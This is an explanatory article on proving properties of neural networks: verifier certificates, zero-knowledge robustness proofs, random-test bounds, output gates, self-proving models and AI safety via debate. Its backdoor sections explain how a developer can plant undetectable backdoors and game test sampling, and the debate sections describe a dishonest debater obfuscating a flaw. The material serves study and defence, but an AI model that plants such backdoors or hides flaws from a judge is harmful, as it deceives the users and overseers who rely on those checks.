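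A verifier needs to split only on undecided units, which its bounds allow to be either active or inactive. Each split can double the number of cases, so k undecided units can produce 2^k cases. Thirty undecided units could produce more than a billion, and the certificate would need an argument for each. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that memory can run short even for small networks.

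### Verifiers that write certificates

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how a verifier can record a certificate while it searches. The certificate is a tree in which each fork splits on whether one unit is active or inactive, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers that prove a contradiction.

Suppose we want to rule out y ≥ 1.1 for the small network's inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂. For these inputs, y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. Adding these conditions with multipliers of 1 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.1. Farkas's lemma guarantees that multipliers producing a contradiction exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker only has to go through the tree and add up inequalities, which is much simpler than searching for the tree.

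Such certificates can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the verifier Marabou on 45 aircraft-steering networks with 300 ReLUs each. The average certificate contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers and took 66 seconds to check. For 57 of the 180 claims, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory.

Most of those lists prove intermediate bounds that the final contradictions never use. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the bounds behind it and delete the rest. They also delete bounds that contribute to a contradiction but aren't needed for it. For example, if a total must be negative and comes to −2, a bound that lowers it by only 1 is unnecessary. On the claims that every version could settle, the average certificate shrank to about 53,000 lists and took 8 seconds to check, while verification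 took about 11% longer. Marabou then ran out of memory on 11 claims instead of 57 and proved 104 instead of 82.

A certificate can be shorter if the checker does more of the work. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) uses certificates that contain the tree but no multipliers, so the checker has to solve an optimisation problem at each leaf. In a test with 400 true claims about 16 networks of up to 1.7 million parameters, the system proved and checked 363 within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. Most trees had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but the largest had more than 10,000.

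That checker has only 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but it relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Turning such a program into a circuit would take a lot of computation. For an interactive proof of the check, it would be better for the prover to solve the leaf problems beforehand and add the multipliers and any further splits to the certificate. Checking the multipliers means adding up inequalities, which sum-check handles well.

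An error in the checker would undermine every certificate it accepts. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore used Imandra, a system for computer-checked proofs, to write a checker for Marabou's certificates and prove it correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). This checker can't handle some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. *Picid*, a newer verifier from Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), writes its certificates in a standard format that several existing checkers can read. On networks with 64 to 1,024 ReLUs, more than 99.9% of its certificates passed an independent check. Picid gave one wrong answer, and the certificate for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error.

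### What verifiers can settle today

The 2026 verification contest shows how far verifiers have come when they don't have to write certificates. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines lines with splitting and runs on a GPU. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted |
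|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft steering | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a claim is to prove. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGG-16 but left 77 unresolved for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Difficulty also depends on the set of inputs and the operations inside the network. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products less well than they approximate a single ReLU.

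A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer claims hold. It got full points for these because no other tool found a counterexample, but ten of its answers on other problems were counted as wrong. The contest results don't show whether ACT found a better method or made a mistake on the claims that only it settled. A certificate for each claim would let others check.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 claims. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. With a sound checker, it wouldn't matter who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the contest.

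### Proving a property of a secret network

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has trained a network to predict patients' risk. Users want to know that small changes in the reported symptoms won't change the prediction, but the weights could reveal patients' data, so the hospital can't publish them. It can commit to the weights and prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid certificate.

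In 2022 Ning Luo and colleagues showed how to prove that a logical formula has no solution without revealing the steps of the proof. The prover commits to a resolution proof and then shows that every step is valid. The prover's work grows with the length of the resolution proof. Luo later worked with Zhong and colleagues on PANDA, which does the same for neural networks.

PANDA's prover first runs CROWN as usual, including the computationally intensive search for good lines. It then commits to the weights, the lines and the intermediate results. Like Sable's prover, it combines sum-check with table lookups. The proof covers only the validity of the chosen lines, not the search that found them.

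For a ReLU, the prover shows that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the interval, as in the small network. Some networks use an S-shaped function such as tanh. The gap between a line and an S-shaped curve can be smallest only at the ends of the interval or where the curve is parallel to the line, which happens at no more than two points. Checking at most four points is therefore enough to show that the line bounds the curve over the whole interval.

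Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that read 28-by-28-pixel pictures of digits, using one processor core:

| Network | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 units per hidden layer | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 units per hidden layer | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 units per hidden layer | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
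| The same size, with tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

For the four-layer networks, which have 2.9 million parameters, CROWN's matrix products take nearly 2,000 times as many multiplications as one run of the network.

Each proof covers the pictures close to one given picture. Proofs for 100 pictures on the four-layer ReLU network would take more than six hours on one core. PANDA also never splits the problem into cases. This keeps its running time polynomial, but if the lines are too loose, PANDA produces no proof, even when the claim is true.

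The measured program leaves out the masking that would hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding it would multiply the prover's time by a small constant. PANDA also works with rounded whole numbers, and no one has yet proved that its conclusion holds for the original floating-point network, though the differences in tests were small. Azkaban, another system from 2026, accounts for the rounding, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much longer proofs.

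In FairProof, a system from 2024, the prover goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive units, so proving time grows exponentially with the number of units. It can handle networks of only about 100 parameters. On a network with layers of eight and two units, PANDA needed 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time. FairProof's proof was smaller and quicker to check, but it couldn't run on even the smallest digit network in the table.

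If the client's data are secret too, the owner and client can compute the bounds together without showing each other their data. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) do this in 0.1 to 200 seconds in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. The guarantees depend on both sides following the protocol, so the method doesn't protect a client against an owner who cheats.

### Certificates from an explanation

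Verifiers use very little knowledge of how a network works. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, can sometimes supply more. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations from this field to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of small transformers over all inputs. Each transformer has a single attention layer, reads K numbers and should output the largest.

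Testing the network on every input of four numbers between 0 and 63 would take about 16.8 million runs and give its exact accuracy. If somebody has worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, a proof could instead check how much more strongly the network attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, and assume the worst case for everything else.

This proof would be far shorter but would guarantee a lower accuracy, because it would combine worst cases for different parts of the network that may never occur together, just as the two ReLUs in the small network never reach 1 together. With a better explanation, the proof relies less on worst-case assumptions, so it can be both short and tight. A wrong explanation gives a poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends grading explanations by this method, which Wu and colleagues (2024)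 and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also used.

The main obstacle is noise in the weights. Trained weights follow the explained pattern only roughly, and the deviations have no structure that a short proof could use. The proof has to assume the worst case for all of them, and these assumptions add up from one step to the next. The 2024 proofs also contain a part that couldn't be shortened, about how the network copies the number it attends to. The networks in those proofs were far simpler than a real language model, which has many layers and other components besides attention.

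*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behavior of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for tiny changes around single inputs. These changes are made to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and they are much smaller than the change caused by replacing a word. For 20 of 50 sample texts, the method certified that the predicted next token stays the same under changes of up to 0.002.

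The method behind these certificates estimates an error and multiplies it by a safety factor chosen through tests, so even they aren't strict proofs. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the rate to 54%, but some of those certificates were false. With a factor of 2, none of the 450 test cases, which also included a smaller model, produced a false certificate, but no theorem guarantees this for other inputs.

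### Training networks to be easier to certify

Developers can also train networks to be easier to certify. They often train a network on inputs designed to fool it, and it may then resist every known attack. But verifiers usually can't prove that it is robust in a reasonable time, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). *Certified training* instead minimises a quantity that includes a provable bound. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds are tight, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

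Certified training works, but the resulting networks make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The 2026 paper narrows this accuracy gap by training a certifiable network to match the internal values of a more accurate one.

Some claims remain hard to settle even after certified training. The 2026 contest included 60 claims about six image classifiers trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 open. The organisers had deliberately included difficult cases, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

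*Globally robust* networks come with a limit L on how fast the difference between any two scores can change as the input changes. If L is 10 and the highest score leads by 0.5, no change to the input smaller than 0.05 can alter the answer. The owner would have to prove only once that L holds for the committed weights. After that, a proof of a single run that also compares the two highest scores would show that the answer stays the same for every input close enough to that one. Proving this universal claim about an input's neighbourhood would take little more computation than proving the single run, as long as L is small enough to be useful.

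L has to be a true upper limit. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs often estimated it with methods that can give too low a value, and that an attacker could exploit the resulting false certificates. Their paper, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, presents a replacement that they proved correct with Dafny, a language for writing verified programs.

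### Writing the property as a formula

VNN-LIB 2.0, the contest's new format for stating properties, can express more than the old one, including claims that compare two networks or two runs of the same network, but some desired properties are still hard to express numerically.

The hospital's users want to know that a typo or a synonym won't change the predicted risk. The closest claims in the contest are about networks that classify sentences, including medical questions. These networks have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 numbers representing the sentence as input. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims about them, proving 418 and refuting 662. Each proof covers a range of values for those 30 numbers, so it doesn't apply to a sentence with a typo if the typo moves the values outside that range, which it may.

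## What can proofs of individual runs say about a network's behaviour?

Even if nobody can find a certificate for a claim about every input, proofs of single runs can support two weaker guarantees. If a developer proves the results of a random test, outsiders learn roughly how often the network breaks a rule. If a service releases each answer only with a proof that the answer obeys the rule, no user receives one that breaks it, however often the network does so.

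### How much a clean test establishes

The developer first commits to the weights. A public source of randomness then picks N test inputs, and the developer proves the network's output on each. Anyone can score the outputs, or the developer can include the scoring in the proof.

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn input. The probability that N independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound equals δ when p is ln(1/δ)/N, so a network with a higher failure rate would pass with probability below δ. After a test without failures, one can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

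p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. The 95% means that a network with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one test. It is not the probability that this network's failure rate is within the bound.

Sable's price of 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds per proof gives these costs on one GPU:

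| Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Tests, all passed | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 hours | $19 |
| Above 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 11 days | $640 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 321 days | $19,200 |
| Above 1 in a million | 3 million | 8.8 years | $192,000 |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising confidence by reducing δ from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many tests for the same failure rate.

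Most networks fail some tests, and a similar bound then applies to their measured accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true accuracy differs from the accuracy measured on N random tests by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), with confidence 1 − δ. If a network answers 9,000 out of 10,000 random questions correctly, its accuracy on questions of that kind is between 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence.

### Commit first, then sample

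If the developer knew the test inputs before committing to the network, it could train the network on them or build in a table of the right answers. A network that was right on those 10,000 inputs and wrong on all others would pass. The bound assumes that the inputs are independent of the network, so they must be drawn after the developer commits to it.

The developer must not control the draw either. If it picked the inputs by hashing only its own commitment, it could change one weight slightly, get a new commitment and a new set of inputs, and repeat until it found a set without failures. A network that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 tests. The developer can stop each attempt at the first failure, after about 1,000 ordinary runs on average, and needs no proofs until an attempt succeeds. At the speed of Sable's model, the search would cost about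 $30,000. Using a random number that an independent body publishes after the commitment to pick the inputs prevents this.

A missing proof also has to count as a failure, because otherwise the developer could leave out the runs that went badly. And the developer has to publish every commitment it enters for the test. If it secretly entered 20 networks with failure rates just above 3 in 10,000, about one would pass by luck.

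### Verifiable evaluations

Companies that keep their models' weights secret usually ask the public to trust the test scores they report. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) replaces this trust with proofs. A *zkSNARK* is a short non-interactive argument that hides secret data, here the weights.

Their system, built on a toolkit called ezkl, first turns the network into a circuit. The developer runs the network on a test set and proves each run, and every proof includes the same hash of the weights. The developer then publishes the results in one of two main forms:

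- A bundle of all the proofs and outputs, from which anyone can compute the score. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the bundle takes less than 100 megabytes.
- A single further proof that all the runs are valid and lead to the stated score, which keeps the individual outputs secret.

The bundle lets outsiders check things the developer didn't think of. For example, they can check whether a face recognition system with a good overall score does worse on some groups of people. But a competitor can train a copy of the network on the published outputs. The single proof prevents that, but it takes more computation and doesn't let outsiders run these extra checks.

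A good score is of little use to customers if the company then serves them a different network. South and colleagues therefore let a customer challenge any later answer, and the company has to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash. If the company used another network for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would catch it with 95% probability, as in the first row of the table. The number of challenges needed doesn't depend on how many answers the company gives.

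The experiments included image classifiers and small language models. The proofs show that some network with the committed weights reaches the score. Because the test sets were public and fixed, that network could have been trained on the test questions. South and colleagues call the choice of data critical and allow for test sets that change.

Newer systems can handle much larger models, though not all of them suit a test of this size. Because Sable's proofs leak the weights, two tests with 10,000 proofs each would expose a secret model completely. FlashProve avoids this, and at the speed Solberg reports, it could prove 10,000 windows of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours on one GPU. By default, it certifies one token per window, which is enough for multiple-choice questions but not for essays. Song describes a weight commitment for FlashProve-Next that hides the weights and can be reused without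 limit, but FlashProve-Next checks only samples of each run.

### What random inputs miss

Suppose a network fails on exactly one of 2^64 equally likely inputs. A test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 5 in 10^16 chance of including that input, so the network almost certainly passes. The tester can then correctly conclude that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but anyone who knows the bad input can still make the network fail whenever they like.

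Random sampling does not save work when a claim covers every input. To rule out a single bad input among about a million with 95% confidence, a tester would need 3.1 million random draws, three times as many runs as trying every input once.

Ordinary failures can still be numerous when the failure rate is low. If a service answers ten million requests a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures a day.

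The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose 1% of the test questions are about medicine, and the network passes all 10,000. Its failures could still all be in medicine, where the failure rate could be as high as 3%. In a hospital where half of the questions are medical, the failure rate could then be 1.5%, fifty times the rate on questions drawn as in the test. In general, if no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate on inputs drawn as in the test. If the inputs in use include a kind that never occurs in the test, no such c exists, and the test provides no bound for that kind.

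People who look for failures on purpose don't draw their inputs at random, so the bound doesn't limit how often they succeed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing cleverly chosen inputs instead of random ones can still fail completely when the developer is dishonest.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get the decision they want by slightly changing any application. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

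The first construction works for any network and uses *digital signatures*. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check. The altered network checks whether some minor details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two networks differ would require forging a signature. This holds for every efficient tester, including one that chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Even someone who has seen several manipulated inputs can't produce a new one.

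Proofs of single runs don't help here, because they only confirm outputs that the tester could have observed anyway. The construction assumes secure signature schemes, which exist if one-way functions exist.

Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has both the weights and the training data, but it works only for particular training methods. In one, called *random Fourier features*, the network computes many randomly chosen waves from the input, and training decides how much each wave counts. The attacker trains the network as prescribed and tampers only with the choice of waves. The waves look random, but a secret shift of the input moves them by about half a period, which reverses their signs and therefore the decision.

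Detecting this backdoor would require solving certain lattice problems. Cryptographers also rely on these problems being hard when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLUs. It assumes that nobody can efficiently find a large group of people who all know each other hidden in an otherwise random social network. They leave open whether such backdoors are possible for other popular training methods, so the result doesn't show that somebody could hide one this well in the weights of a large language model.

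Backdoors of the second kind would also limit certificates. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in them that no efficient program can detect from the weights. An efficient program that certified the honestly trained networks would have to certify the backdoored ones too, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. But a backdoored network isn't robust, because a small change to any input can reverse its answer. Any efficient and sound program can therefore certify almost none of the honestly trained networks.

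### Defences that don't need detection

Training is itself one run of a program, so a company could prove that it trained the network as agreed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this defence and point out that an attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The client would therefore have to supply those numbers, or both sides would have to generate them together. Proving a training run also takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only a client who already knows how the network should be trained but lacks the computers to do it. If the company also contributes the expertise, there may be no agreed procedure to check.

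"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also considers two simpler defences. Training the delivered network a little further might disrupt a backdoor, but the paper shows that the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input helps only if the client knows how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

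In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove some backdoors without looking for them. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 97 but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user can draw a random number, say 50, and have the program compute 20 + 50, 30 − 50, and the sum of those two results. If all three answers are right, they are 70, 77 and 50, and the last is the correct sum. The chance that at least one is wrong is below one half, so the user can repeat this with fresh random numbers and take the most common result.

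A similar method works for networks that predict a number, if the right answers lie close to a linear function of the input. Take the function 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 1, and a network whose backdoor makes it output −5 at x = 1. To find the value at x = 1, the user instead asks for the network's outputs at two random points, say 0.2 and 0.6, and gets 1.4 and 2.2. The straight line through these values gives the correct answer, 3, at x = 1. With more than one input variable, the user picks two random points on a line through the input of interest. Each point on its own is as random as an ordinary test input, so a network that does well on random tests is very probably right at both. The user repeats this several times and takes the median result.

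The user never relies on the network's answer at the suspicious input, so it doesn't matter whether that answer was manipulated. The number of questions the user asks doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes about n examples. But small errors in the network's ordinary answers can grow in proportion to n. If the errors in the real data are harmless noise, a refined version of the method slows this growth and prevents an attacker from pushing the average result in either direction.

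These defences require the network to be accurate on random inputs and the right answers to follow a known simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The client can confirm the first condition with a random test like the one above, but has to assume the second. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method of this kind works for every distribution of inputs and answers. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems.

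### Checking each answer before release

A service can also check the network's outputs without changing the network. It places a small program, the gate, between the network and the user. The gate releases an answer y to an input x only if it has a valid proof of φ(x, y), and otherwise it returns "no answer".

For every input, this system either obeys the rule or returns no answer. This universal claim is easy to prove because it depends only on the gate. For example, on inputs between −1 and 1, the network max(0, 2x + 1) exceeds the limit of 2 whenever x is above 0.5. With a gate that blocks every output above 2, the system never releases an output above the limit, but it withholds answers for a quarter of the input range.

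Here the gate can compare two numbers. It needs a proof if the rule is hard to check from the answer alone, such as a rule that the answer must be the largest possible flow through a network of pipes, or if the rule refers to something secret. For example, a company might run a secret filter network on every answer and prove that the filter accepted it. The user then knows that the filter ran and accepted the answer, but not that this result was correct.

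If the proofs have a soundness error, it applies to each answer separately. With an error of 2^−40, the chance of accepting any wrong answer among a million is at most about one in a million.

The service also has to wait for each proof. South and colleagues suggest releasing the answer immediately and proving it later, which they call "predict, then prove". This makes violations discoverable but doesn't prevent them.

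### Models that prove their own answers

The network itself can learn to produce the proof for the gate. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such networks *self-proving models*. They start with a verifier that people have written for one task and proved sound. A model is β-self-proving if, with probability at least β, it convinces the verifier that its answer to a random input is correct.

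The success rate β is an average over inputs, while soundness holds for every input and every prover. A user whose model scores 90% on algebra tests doesn't know whether its answer to a particular question is correct. With a self-proving model, the user can run the verifier on that answer.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train these models:

- *Transcript learning* shows the model conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, and the model learns to predict the prover's messages. Doubly-efficient proofs are useful here because an ordinary computer can run their honest provers and generate the examples.
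- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* lets the model try for itself. It produces an answer and a proof, and the training program adjusts the weights only if the verifier accepts. This needs no examples, but the model has to succeed now and then from the start.

For some tasks, finding a proof for a given problem is hard, but one can choose the proof first and construct a problem to match. For example, to get a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1, one can choose the factors and then test whether their product plus one is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how the program generated them instead of learning the task.

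They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that

1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides the left side, and therefore 53, so no common divisor can be larger. Suppose a cheating prover claimed that the answer was 1. It does divide both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no proof for 1 exists. The soundness error is zero.

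The models had 6.3 million parameters, and the test used 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000 that were not in the training data:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

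In the last row, the training examples also contained the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so it learned more than those steps. These training runs took about 75 minutes each, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month on a single GPU.

A gate would release 96% of this last model's answers, all of them correct. It would withhold the 1.4% that are wrong, along with 2.6% that are right but lack a valid proof. The model trained on answers alone is wrong less often, on 0.2% of its answers, but its users can't tell which ones. With plain transcript learning, the gate would withhold more than a third of all answers even though they are correct.

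A computer can find greatest common divisors quickly without a neural network, so the experiment demonstrates the training methods rather than a practical use. According to Amit and colleagues, a later version of verifier feedback, called *reinforcement learning from verifiable reward*, is now commonly used to train large language models.

### What the gate leaves open

The gate gives the same guarantee about released answers whether the network is carefully trained, random or backdoored, so the guarantee provides no information about the network. If somebody copies the weights and runs them without the gate, nothing blocks bad answers. A long series of valid answers gives some evidence about the failure rate, but only as much as a random test would, and only for similar inputs.

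The gate also can't make the network answer, so a network that never produced a valid proof would obey every rule but be useless. Where giving no answer is dangerous, as in steering an aircraft, the system needs a fallback action that also obeys the rule. A dishonest developer could also train the network to fail on purpose for certain people, who would then get no answer.

A backdoor can still affect every choice that the rule leaves open. The bank's gate could block any loan above five times the applicant's income, but an attacker with the key could still get approval for any amount up to that limit. The bank mainly wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and nobody can prove that on the day of the decision.

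Some rules apply to several runs together, such as the rule that two applicants who differ only in name must get the same decision. The gate can run the network on both applications and compare the results. This doubles the work and checks only the names the gate tries.

Somebody also has to write a sound verifier for each task, and in the experiments so far each task needs its own model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too. But unless somebody proves that the trained verifier is sound, it may accept wrong answers, so there is no longer a guarantee that every released answer is correct. Chen and colleagues note that self-proving models are meant for computations that already have interactive proofs. This excludes, for example, checking whether a passage in a legal contract is correct if only a person can judge it.

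## What changes when correctness depends on human judgment?

Suppose a language model drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses. A lawyer can judge whether any given clause is acceptable, but nobody can write that judgment as a formula, and paying the lawyer to read every clause of every draft costs too much. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use contracts as their main example and note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

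Researchers model the lawyer as an *oracle*, a function O that anyone can query without seeing how it works. O takes a question as a string of bits and returns yes or no. The computation is then an ordinary circuit with extra gates that call O. For the claim "every clause is acceptable", the circuit has 10,000 such gates and combines their answers with "and". An oracle can also represent a web search or a sensor.

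### Why the algebra stops working

GKR works back through a circuit by evaluating the extension of each layer at random points. At an oracle gate, the verifier would need the extension of O at a point such as (2, 4), but O is defined only on inputs made of 0s and 1s. The value at (2, 4) depends on every entry in O's table, as in the earlier four-entry example. If the inputs are 100 bits long, the table has 2^100 entries. The prover could send a value, but the verifier couldn't check that value by reducing it to a simpler claim, because the verifier can't see any gates inside O.

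A theorem about proof systems *relativizes* if it stays true when every machine involved can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because when the oracle gives random answers, a machine with polynomial memory can settle some questions that have no interactive proof.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That requirement makes sense for tasks that only a person can judge, but algebraic methods still work for tasks with an exact verifier, such as finding a greatest common divisor.

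### A limit for any single prover

No protocol with one prover can avoid this for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for the *random oracle model* (ROM), in which O's answers are random. For some computations with t steps, the verifier has to query O a number of times proportional to t, however many messages it exchanges with the prover.

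Suppose a lawyer accepts all 10,000 clauses of a contract, and an honest prover convinces a verifier of this, even though the verifier asks the lawyer about only 100 of them. Now suppose the lawyer instead objects to one clause, chosen at random. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program as if the lawyer had accepted that clause too. The conversation stays the same unless one of the verifier's 100 questions is about that clause, which has a probability of 1%. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim about 99% of the time.

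The cheating prover does hardly any more work than the honest one. The result therefore also covers arguments, so cryptography doesn't help.

This reasoning requires two oracles that differ in very few answers, with the claim true under one and false under the other. One response is to add a second prover that can point to the difference. The other is to keep one prover and exclude such pairs by restricting the computation or the oracle.

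### Adding a second prover

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. For example, if one model tells a lawyer that a whole contract is acceptable, the other can object to clause 6,214, and the lawyer has to read only that clause.

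With perfect players, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way, compared with only NP if the judge works alone. This result does relativize, because the players take turns fixing the details of the question until a single case is left, and the judge can query O on that case. In a small experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

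Perfect play in a debate may need unlimited computing power. In the *doubly-efficient debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One version resembles the earlier midpoint protocol for long runs, except that the second debater, not the verifier, picks which half to examine, and the choice is no longer random. The second debater has also run the program, so it can trace an error to a single wrong step, which the verifier then checks. For a run of T steps, this takes about log T rounds and a fixed number of queries to O.

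People also disagree with each other, so in another version the debaters state probabilities. Suppose one debater reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, claiming that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater objects, raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

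Small errors in many such probabilities can add up. The theorem therefore requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K · δ. The number of human judgments grows as K², and the protocol as written takes about 20 million judgments even for K = 1.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out its argument in enough detail that a person could in principle check every step. A debater could save work by splitting its claim into a few subclaims and defending only the one its opponent attacks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can exploit this shortcut.

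Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the first debater claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that no range contains a factor of x. The second debater can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, so it knows that one of these statements is false. But it would have to factor x to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Whichever range it challenges, it will probably lose. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

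In *prover–estimator debate*, the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly named the direction of that error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, and the prover earns almost nothing.

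The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a small number. Suppose a drug worked in two thirds of all studies. A quarter of those results would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

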